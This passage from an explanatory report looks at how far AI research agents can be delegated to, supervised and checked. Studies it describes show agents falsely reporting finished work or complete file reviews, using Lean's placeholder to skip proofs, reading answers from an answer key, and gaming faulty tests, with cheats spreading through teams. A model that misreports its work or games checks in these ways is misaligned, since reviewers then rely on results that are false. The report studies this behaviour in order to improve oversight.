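The dollar figures are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, not what the use costs OpenAI. Assuming 20 working days a month, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $48,000 at those prices, about three times the list price of the first four weeks of Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The September data cover most, but not all, of these researchers' use of coding agents.

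eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the "3.1 agent-workdays" figure measures running time and includes subagents. It comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday, which is roughly one agent running day and night, not three extra colleagues for every researcher. The October figure is equivalent to roughly two agents running continuously.

The total measures how long agents run rather than how much they accomplish. An agent that spends ten hours on a hopeless approach adds 1.25 workdays, while a better model that does the same job in one hour adds an eighth of a workday. Olsen and Wood's slow robots had the same effect, since players kept more of them moving without getting more out of each one. The dollar figures have similar problems. EconoTimes notes that they can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models, or because the models and harnesses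 behave differently.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This implies that six people with agents get about as much done as ten without, a gain of two thirds per person. Dividing that gain by 5.7 agent-workdays makes each one worth about 12% of a human workday. The question was hypothetical and the calculation is rough, but the answers suggest that researchers value an hour of an agent's time far less than an hour of a colleague's.

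OpenAI has some evidence closer to results. In August, it ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although it also had much more computing power than before. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours. Agents seem to provide some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

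### How often agents need help

How often an agent needs a person matters more for fan-out. OpenAI used an AI classifier on researchers' sessions with coding agents to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and decide whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. According to the September report, over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

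In November OpenAI used an updated method and reported the share of all such tasks that agents completed without any intervention:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September figure is not directly comparable with these, because it counts only successful tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also make agents look better than they are at research. It is usually clear whether a program runs, but it can be hard to tell whether an analysis supports its conclusion, so the excluded tasks probably include many that need a researcher's judgement.

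The rates also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the increase since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

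Suppose a company delegates only these two types of task, and the agents never improve. The overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 47% if monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task are in the same group.

The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder work, since people may give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more. That would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks over time. Much better models came out between March and October, so they almost certainly explain some of the increase, but the data do not show how much.

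Doubling the success rate doesn't double the number of agents one person can direct. If the agent that works alone for 240 minutes needs 20 minutes of attention after a success and 60 after a failure, then at a success rate of 23% it needs about 51 minutes on average, and the fan-out is 5.7. At 46%, the average is 42 minutes and the fan-out is 6.8, so the researcher gains only about one agent. Perfect success would raise the fan-out to 13, so on these assumptions most of the gain comes from improvements beyond 46%.

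### Four or five at a time

Few researchers have described their own limits, and the numbers they report are small. Schwartz says he keeps four or five projects going at once. Matsen gives no number but describes reaching his limit. He considers unblocking people his main job as head of a group, and he used to drop everything when a project got stuck. This works with students and postdocs, who may then be busy for days. With agents, by the time he had unblocked agents B, C and D, agent A was ready for him again.

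Taken literally, this means that each agent worked alone for about three times as long as it took him to deal with it, which gives a fan-out of 4. Matsen was presumably picking letters, not reporting a measurement. But for several months he could not sleep more than three hours at a time, and he says the records of his code changes prove it. He also says every day felt like Christmas, because he could pursue projects alone that a strong team would once have needed a year just to test for feasibility. He got out of the habit with help from his wife and a renewed commitment to mindfulness and the people in his life.

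The fan-out formula does not account for the researcher's sleep. If a researcher works eight hours a day and the agents stop after four hours without attention, they will be idle for at least half of every 24 hours. An agent that could work alone for 16 hours would fit human working hours much better, since it could start in the evening and have results the next morning.

Most people who use agents are far below these limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that just over 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point in a given week. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of researchers at OpenAI had an average daily peak of at least four agents. But OpenAI's September report, which used the same threshold, counted subagents too, so a researcher could reach it by talking to a single agent that runs three subagents.

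Much larger numbers are possible when agents do not each report to a person. Nobody individually directed the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. A researcher could personally direct a hundred agents only if each could work for eight hours on less than five minutes of attention. A researcher who instead directed five lead agents, each managing ten subagents, would have fifty subagents at work. Hall could have his dozens of agents this way while Trevor still dealt with only a handful. The researcher would read five reports instead of fifty, but would see much less of the work behind each one.

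## Whether the agents' work can be checked

Delegating work saves a professor effort only if judging the results takes less effort than doing the work. Suppose a project would take the professor 40 hours, and an agent gets it right in one of every four attempts. If the professor needs 10 hours to judge each attempt, getting a correct result takes 40 hours of judging on average, so delegating saves no time. If judging takes one hour per attempt, getting a correct result takes four hours on average. Hall's replication of his own paper failed this test because the audit took longer than a student would have needed to do the work.

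The professor will also miss some errors. Suppose an agent is right one time in four, and the professor accepts all of its correct results and one in ten of its wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the professor accepts 25 correct results and 7 or 8 wrong ones, so almost a quarter of the accepted results are wrong. If the agent is right three times in four, the same check leaves only about 3% wrong. Better agents therefore make the accepted results more trustworthy even if nobody gets better at checking.

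| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost in human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof in Lean | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| Rerunning the code | Results that the program does not produce | A wrong method, or a true number in a misleading sentence | Little, if the agent saved everything |
| Review by other agents | Many technical faults | Faults that the models have in common | Almost none |
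| Expert reading | A badly chosen question, an unimportant result, some errors | Most of the errors that experimenters plant | Hours to weeks |

### Reports of success

The easiest check is to read the agent's final message. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in August on 97 scientific workflows, such as measuring how fast cells close a wound from a set of microscope images. Each task listed everything the agent had to hand in, typically a script, tables, figures and a report. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, each completed 20 of the 97.

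Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, where 849 of 970 runs failed. Of the failed runs, 641 (75.5%) still ended with a message that used language of completion, as did 90.1% of the successful runs. The message was therefore almost useless as evidence of success, since about 14.5% of the runs that announced completion had succeeded, compared with 12.5% of all runs.

Some of these agents may have had good reason to think they were finished, because a run passed only if it met every requirement, and many failed runs came close. But agents also said they had finished in 61% of the runs that scored below half marks.

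Newer models fail less often. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that on Terminal-Bench Science, another test built from real research workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. A group that switched to Astra would presumably get fewer false reports, but these scores don't show whether the remaining failures are easier to spot.

In September, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler question in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, whether agents had done the work they reported. Twelve models reviewed folders of files, all small enough for the model to read in full. One of the five tasks, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs before sign-off, is a supervisor's job. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

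Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 was the most thorough model, but it read every file in only 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 39 of the other 53. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

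Smyth and colleagues also tried requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents. The agents then covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. A supervising model that reads only its subagents' reports could be misled in the same way as a professor who reads only the agents' final messages.

False reports can be hard to notice because they are mostly true. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the person who asked for it never got it.

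This problem is relatively easy to fix. Smyth and colleagues counted the files using a record of the agent's actions rather than a model's judgment, and a harness could do the same after every run. It is harder to check whether the agent did the work well.

### Formal proof

Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, regardless of the proof's length or author. Its checking program is kept small so that people can inspect the one thing they have to trust. Human readers can miss errors. Physicists used a result called the generalized quantum Stein's lemma for thirteen years before anyone found a gap in its proof. When researchers later put a new proof into Lean, they found small imprecisions in it too.

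However, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, it will accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime. The statement is true because no such number exists, but we learn nothing about primes from it. In a research paper, a contradiction like this might be spread over a dozen conditions and several pages of definitions.

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one such case, from a formalization in kinetic theory by Joseph Miller. One statement was meant to cover a whole class of functions, but a human reviewer noticed that the definition admitted only the function that is zero everywhere, so the statement was trivially true. They also cite an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), which found hundreds of defects in the problem sets that researchers use to test models on Lean, including missing assumptions and conditions that nothing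 could satisfy.

Models also take shortcuts. Lean has a placeholder, meant for unfinished proofs, that lets a result be assumed without proof. Vamshi and Yang (2026) audited 44 proofs that one model had written for one benchmark. All 44 had compiled, but 19 relied on the placeholder. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, so this shortcut is easy to catch. It is harder to catch a shortcut hidden in a definition, which changes what the statement means without adding anything to the list.

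Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This takes far less time than reading the proof, but the amount of work depends on how new the mathematics is. The formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis were in Lean's main mathematical library before any Lean proof of them existed. An agent that invents its own concepts also has to write new definitions, which nobody has vetted. Lean is therefore most convenient for famous problems, and somewhat less so for the ordinary research that a professor would give to a student.

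Lean has limited but growing use outside mathematics. Chemists have used it to formalize two standard theories of how gases stick to surfaces, with every assumption stated. They still need experiments to test whether those assumptions hold for a real surface.

### Rerunning the code

Most science has no equivalent of Lean, but if a program produced a result, someone can run the program again. People rarely do this with human research, and it often fails when they try. In 2018, Stodden and colleagues requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce 26% of them.

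Agents' work should be easier to check, since the software that runs the agents can save every file and command. But developers often don't publish these records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the execution logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to repeat a run.

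A successful rerun shows that the program produces a certain number, but not that the paper describes the number correctly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers by nine agents on fifteen open research problems. A model judge had failed 114 of the 135 papers for integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from another run, experiment or measure, although commentators had tended to assume that the agents were inventing data.

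The obvious automatic check, searching the files for the number, would have accepted 87 to 95% of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding text matches the source. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct, so a person looking for the errors would still have to read through many correct numbers.

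Even a correctly reported number can mislead. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a paper by DeepSeek V4 Pro that reported a 9.8-fold improvement in detecting objects in images. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, on a scale where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. Rerunning the code would confirm both scores, but a competent supervisor would see at once that neither detector works.

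Agents can also rerun human research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study by Haonan Huang (2026) in which an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers. The agent raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. Some concerns may be mistaken, but few human reviewers would have attempted the calculations.

### Review by other agents

A reviewing agent costs almost nothing and can start at once. Lee and colleagues (2026), cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, found that agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

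Adding reviewers helps less if they all miss some of the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, two reviewers together miss 9% and five miss about 0.2%. But if 20% of errors are of a kind that no current model notices, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest, two reviewers together miss 21%, and adding more can't bring that below 20%.

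Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

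independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391), where *k* is the number of judges

| Judges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.52 |

The second judge adds the equivalent of 0.44 of an independent vote. Expanding the panel from 9 judges to 100 adds only 0.34, and no panel can provide more than about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

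Using models from different companies did not help much, and the pair with the most strongly correlated errors was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The models Kohli tested are old, though, and classifying sentences is very different from reviewing research, so the exact figures may not apply to a panel of today's models. The formula still applies, and a group could measure the correlation for its own panel by planting errors in its drafts.

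The pass rate also depends on which model judges the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model judge 30 of the papers, it ranked the developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. A group reporting that its papers "passed AI review" should therefore name the model that reviewed them.

Money for review is better spent on adding a different kind of check than on repeating the same one. A model that shares the author's blind spot may approve a faulty calculation however many times it reviews it, but a Lean proof or a new measurement could still expose the error.

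### How cheating spreads

The models in Kohli's panel never saw each other's answers, but agents in a research group usually see each other's work, because building on it is much of the reason for having a group.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects agents' honesty. The paper, published in November 2026, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to game the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Writing code just to get past the faulty test counted as cheating.

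When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats helped less than one would hope. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents may copy a cheat because an "accepted" label looks like permission, which some gave as their reason. They may also copy a rejected cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

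Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that an agent could not pass honestly, which made cheating unusually tempting. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it starts in a real research group.

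These results suggest that the most important rule for running a team of agents is to be careful about what the shared record accepts, because one faulty check can affect every agent that reads it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. The timing of a warning also matters. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that had no label, 20% of the other agents cheated, but when the record had already accepted the cheat, 82% did. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

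Starting each task with a fresh agent also seems to help. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A group could also keep its reviewers from reading each other's verdicts, since reviewers who follow each other would count as even fewer independent votes.

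These rules make it harder for agents to coordinate, because they also use the shared record for that. The thousand agents in the second Fermat run could share their work fairly safely because Lean checked every proof, but a group that relies on a weaker check has more reason to keep its agents' work separate.

Errors that spread between agents also make it harder to judge a group from a sample of its work. Ten sound papers from one team would be good evidence about the eleventh if errors were independent. But if errors spread within teams, an auditor learns more by checking one paper from each of ten teams than ten papers from one team.

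### Expert reading

Only an expert can reliably tell when a result answers the wrong question or doesn't matter. An expert can also notice when something looks too good, as Schwartz did with Claude's adjusted plots. But experts are slow, and they miss a lot.

In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, the earliest from 1998, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and training them made little difference. If each reviewer found 30% of the errors, three working independently would together miss about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and they would miss more if they tended to notice the same ones.

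A supervisor should do better than a journal's reviewer, because a supervisor has followed the project and can ask for the data. Even so, Schwartz at first missed the worst mistake in a paper on his own subject. Some proofs are too difficult for people to check fully. Referees spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify it, and a computer later checked it. It would be unfair to reject agents' reviews for missing errors that human reviewers would also miss.

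Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the results that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change. This is sensible, but it takes more work than it may seem. If experts check 60 results and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, assuming they would notice every error. If they would notice only a third of errors, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 15%.

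Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days per paper for checking their own drafts. At that rate, one expert would need about nine months to check 60 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol was less than two months old when GPT-6 Astra replaced it. A field would need to split the audit among many experts to finish it while the model was still in use.

### Verification debt

Nobody can check everything, so a group has to decide which checks can wait. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines "verification debt" as the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a result. An untested idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as untested, but it does once a later claim or decision depends on it.

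Unchecked work can accumulate quickly when results build on one another. If every result supports two new ones, an error in the first puts 30 others in doubt after four rounds (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). OpenAI published its October manuscripts at different stages of verification and later revised or withdrew some of them. Anyone who had already built on those would have had to recheck their own work.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that a research group keep a map linking each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests. The map records whether a person or a model proposed the claim and who has checked it. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the group can follow the links and reopen everything that depends on it. The map should also expose circular reasoning, where several claims support each other but have no outside support.

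The map also contains "decision gates", such as the start of an expensive experiment. Before the group passes a gate, a named person either checks the claims the next stage depends on or explicitly accepts the risk. Agents may draw and update the map, but people decide what counts as checked.

Celik and Al-Hashimi have not tested whether their proposal saves time or catches errors. Keeping the map accurate could become a burden, particularly if the agents maintaining it also overstate what they have done. The best evidence that something like the proposal can work comes from Prove2Me, which kept a similar map during the first Fermat run. In that run, Lean determined what counted as checked. In most other fields a person would have to do this, and the gates would limit the agents to that person's pace. The map would at least help that person start with the claims that support the most other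 work.

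## Whether an AI can choose problems and manage a team

If a model could also make the supervisor's decisions, the agents would no longer have to wait for a person. Those decisions require three abilities, which reports of success often mix together. The first is dividing a problem into parts that agents can work on and combining their answers. The second is judging progress, which means noticing when an approach has failed, when a result is weaker than it looks, and when the work is good enough to stop. The third is choosing a problem that is worth solving and that the group has a fair chance of solving.

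A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model managing work on the network that predicts stellar spectra might assign the right tasks to the right agents but miss that the test data had the wrong scale. Or it might catch the scaling error without knowing whether astronomers needed a better network. The large mathematical runs are mainly evidence that models can divide work.

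### Why teams settle on one idea too early

Researchers have studied for decades how people manage other people. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested whether some of what they learned also applies to agents. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, and organized the agents in three ways:

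| Organization | Share solved | Equivalent number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 of 23 |
| A team of four | 57% | 13 of 23 |
| A phased organization | 78% | 18 of 23 |

Agents that work together tend to agree too soon. Lattimer and colleagues call it an "idea basin" when the system settles into one line of reasoning and stays there. Agents that run on the same model probably favour the same approach from the start. Once one agent writes it down, the others read it before developing an alternative, and agents tend to go along with what they read even when it is wrong.

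Organizing the work in phases delays agreement among the agents. They first explore alternatives, which keeps one early idea from crowding out the rest. A team then checks each promising answer, giving it criticism that it would not get from an agent working alone.

Suppose each approach to a problem has a one in four chance of working, and the agents can tell when one has worked. Four agents that all follow the same idea will succeed 25% of the time. If they try four independent ideas, at least one will work 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

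The phased organization's gain over the team of four, the last step in the table, could partly be luck, because there were only 23 problems. Even if the phased organization solved every problem the team did and five more, a difference at least that one-sided would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gain over independent agents is twice as large and much harder to attribute to chance.

However, people designed the phases, so the experiment shows that agents benefit a great deal from good management, but not that a model can provide it. A group can still reuse the design without a manager, as the Fermat agents did with Prove2Me.

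Other researchers have found idea basins in single agents too. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often get stuck at very different scores, and that a lot of extra computing does not close the gap. To fix this, the harness periodically copies the agent into several parallel runs, each of which keeps the files but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the copy with the highest score continues and the others stop.

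With the same amount of computing, this method raised the average score across 13 long research and engineering tasks by 66% compared with one continuous run, and by 44% compared with the best of several separate runs. It doesn't need a supervisor's judgment, but it does need a score to decide which copy continues.

### When a coordinator helps

Management researchers have long held that no one structure suits every task, and Lattimer and colleagues found the same with AI agents. In an environment called ProgramLab, they ran the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and using it improved performance by up to 13 percentage points.

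Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared more structures on more tasks. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In the others, up to four agents worked separately, debated as equals, took orders from a coordinating model, or took orders and also talked to each other. Every arrangement got about the same total amount of computing. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task. These are their averages for the central coordinator:

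| Task | Single agent | With a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The run records show why the extreme results occurred. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed a merger's effect on operations, and none had to wait for the others.

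In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the materials on the grid and craft it. The coordinator instead asked one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the last job was necessary, and the messages used computing that the agents needed for planning. A sensible human supervisor would have given the whole task to one agent. But Kim and colleagues had fixed the structure in advance, so a coordinator free to skip the delegation might have done better.

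Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, because the overhead of coordination outweighed what it could add. The models in the study are old, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest, and today's models would pass 45% on many of these tests. Teams may still help, though, because people give better models harder tasks. The independent agents in Lattimer's experiment solved 35% of their problems, which is below Kim's threshold, and a team did help there. A group can also buy more computing when it adds agents, which Kim and colleagues deliberately ruled out in their study.

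Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and centrally coordinated agents 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

A coordinator can revise a plan as well as assign its parts. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean. Earlier systems split a hard statement into easier ones and, if they could not prove one of those, split it again. This wastes effort when the statement is false or the original plan was wrong. In Maestro, an agent that fails has to report why. A coordinating model that can see the whole proof then gives the agent advice, corrects the statement, or replaces that part of the plan.

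With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 theorems from recent research, versus 19 for the same model in its ordinary coding harness. This is good evidence that a model can judge progress when its agents fail and explain the failure. But Lean gives the model a big advantage, because an agent can't mistake an invalid proof for a success.

Some researchers favor teams without a coordinator. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) argue in *AutoScientists* that a central planner with fixed objectives struggles to keep several lines of work going, adapt as the evidence changes and remember which directions have failed. This objection applies less to planners that can revise their plans, as Maestro's can.

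### A supervisor that may not suggest anything

Station is a simulated research community without a central planner. Its agents choose what to investigate, run experiments, write to each other and publish papers in a shared archive. Wesley (2026) reports in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* that the agents found new results on five mathematical problems, including new ways to arrange 604 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one. Such problems have a clear measure of success.

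Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried Station on open-ended questions. They worried that the agents would drop hard questions for easy ones and then convince themselves that the easy ones were important. To prevent this, they added a supervisor with much narrower powers than the lead agent in CosmoEvolve.

Six agents take part, running on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Time passes in ticks, and every agent responds once per tick. When an agent that runs on GPT-5.5 publishes a paper, it becomes the supervisor if the post is vacant. It then has to give up running experiments and publishing. Its main duties are:

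- to approve a proposal from each agent, which must explain why a serious human researcher would find the question meaningful
- to hold the agent to that direction for at least 60 ticks, and turn down almost every request to change it sooner
- to meet each agent by mail, usually every ten ticks, and ask what it has done and what it will do next

The supervisor may not propose research questions or give detailed technical advice, and its instructions tell it that it is not a principal investigator. Du and Chung also required each agent to stop every 50 ticks and review its own work as an outside human expert would.

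Du and Chung gave agents the main questions of three machine learning papers that conferences had selected for talks, but withheld the findings and disabled web access. One question was whether an AI trained on a box-pushing puzzle plans its moves in advance. They divided that paper's main findings into 11 parts, and a model judged how many the agents had rediscovered with supporting evidence. On a sample of reports, the model's verdicts matched those of one of the paper's authors in 64 of 66 cases.

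| System, on the puzzle question | Findings recovered | Average length of a project |
|---|---|---|
| Station with supervisor and self-review | 75.8% | 67.0 ticks |
| Station without either | 57.9% | 55.5 ticks |
| OpenAI's Codex with subagents | 6.1% | Not measured |

The supervisor and the self-review together added about two findings out of eleven. The gain was largest for experiments that altered the AI's internal plan to see whether its moves changed. The agents could run these experiments only by building on their earlier results. Du and Chung didn't test the two additions separately, so the supervisor's own contribution is unknown. Projects also ran longer, as expected, since the supervisor didn't let agents end them early.

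Station did far better than Codex even without a supervisor, so most of its lead must come from something other than the supervisor. The two also differ in their models and workflow, and Du and Chung do not attribute the lead to the lack of central control.

Running Station for longer added little. Over all three questions, it had recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 ticks and 62.7% after 300. If the agents had mainly lacked persistence, the last 200 ticks would probably have added more. The agents may have reached the limit of what they could discover.

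A rule against quitting is also only a small part of supervision. The Station supervisor mostly has to count to 60, while a good professor has to judge each project to decide whether to forbid a student from quitting or insist on it.

The agents chose directions less well than the recovery figures suggest. One of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. Many concerned small details that would reveal little about the main question. The author might prefer the questions in their own paper, and the excluded proposals were probably the ones they would have liked best. Still, the agents spent much of their effort on questions that an expert did not want answered.

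The agents did better on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for cats by training on strings of numbers the other model wrote. Du and Chung gave the agents a short introduction and some general directions. The agents found that the student model picked up the preference most strongly when the trainable part added to it was medium-sized. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern, but it disappeared in later work that used enough data and a better learning rate. The agents followed the same promising lead as human experts and were probably misled by it in the same way.

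### A society of 936 agents

In the autumn of 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published the largest test so far of what agents investigate when people give them only a topic. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace and wrote 936 studies (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*).

The human operators provided the hardware, budgets and research topics. They were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Most of the agents' experiments used small open-weight language models, so that other agents could check the results by running code.

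The agents developed some good research habits. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected themselves before their studies came out. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so most agents were willing to publish disappointing results. Agents also audited studies by recomputing headline findings from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

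One laboratory founded a journal, whose agents handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When the credit ran out and the reviewers stopped, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Shortly after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it.

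Agents judged work much better when they ran the code. Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A supervising model that acted on every major criticism without testing it would have been wrong about half the time.

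The agents also often misinterpreted their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

Ahmad and colleagues measured novelty in two ways. In one, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, without seeing who had written them. The agent papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for claiming no more than the evidence supported, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The ratings may be unreliable, because all 21 text-only judging set-ups the researchers tried failed a basic check that used scrambled text.

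The other comparison took continual learning, which is about how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. It set the agents' 125 main studies against 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted:

| | Agent studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

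This comparison favours the human papers, which had already passed selection, while the agent studies include everything the agents wrote on the subject. If a conference accepted a quarter of the agent studies (31 of 125) and always preferred those with something new, it would accept all 25 novel studies, which would make up about 80% of the accepted papers. If it instead always preferred studies that offered fixes, only about 45% of the accepted papers would offer one. Selection could therefore explain most of the gap in novelty, but a large gap in useful solutions would remain.

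The agents typically built a test, found a problem with it and stopped. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. The agents rarely built long chains of work on each other's papers, and when they could see each other's scores, the whole community crowded into an idea basin around an early leader.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that agents still need human guidance. This is a reasonable guess, but the study compared the agents' work with human papers, not with the work of agents under closer guidance. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who believe that their own guidance mostly got in the way, could accept all the figures and still disagree that more guidance would help.

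### Two papers that experts rejected

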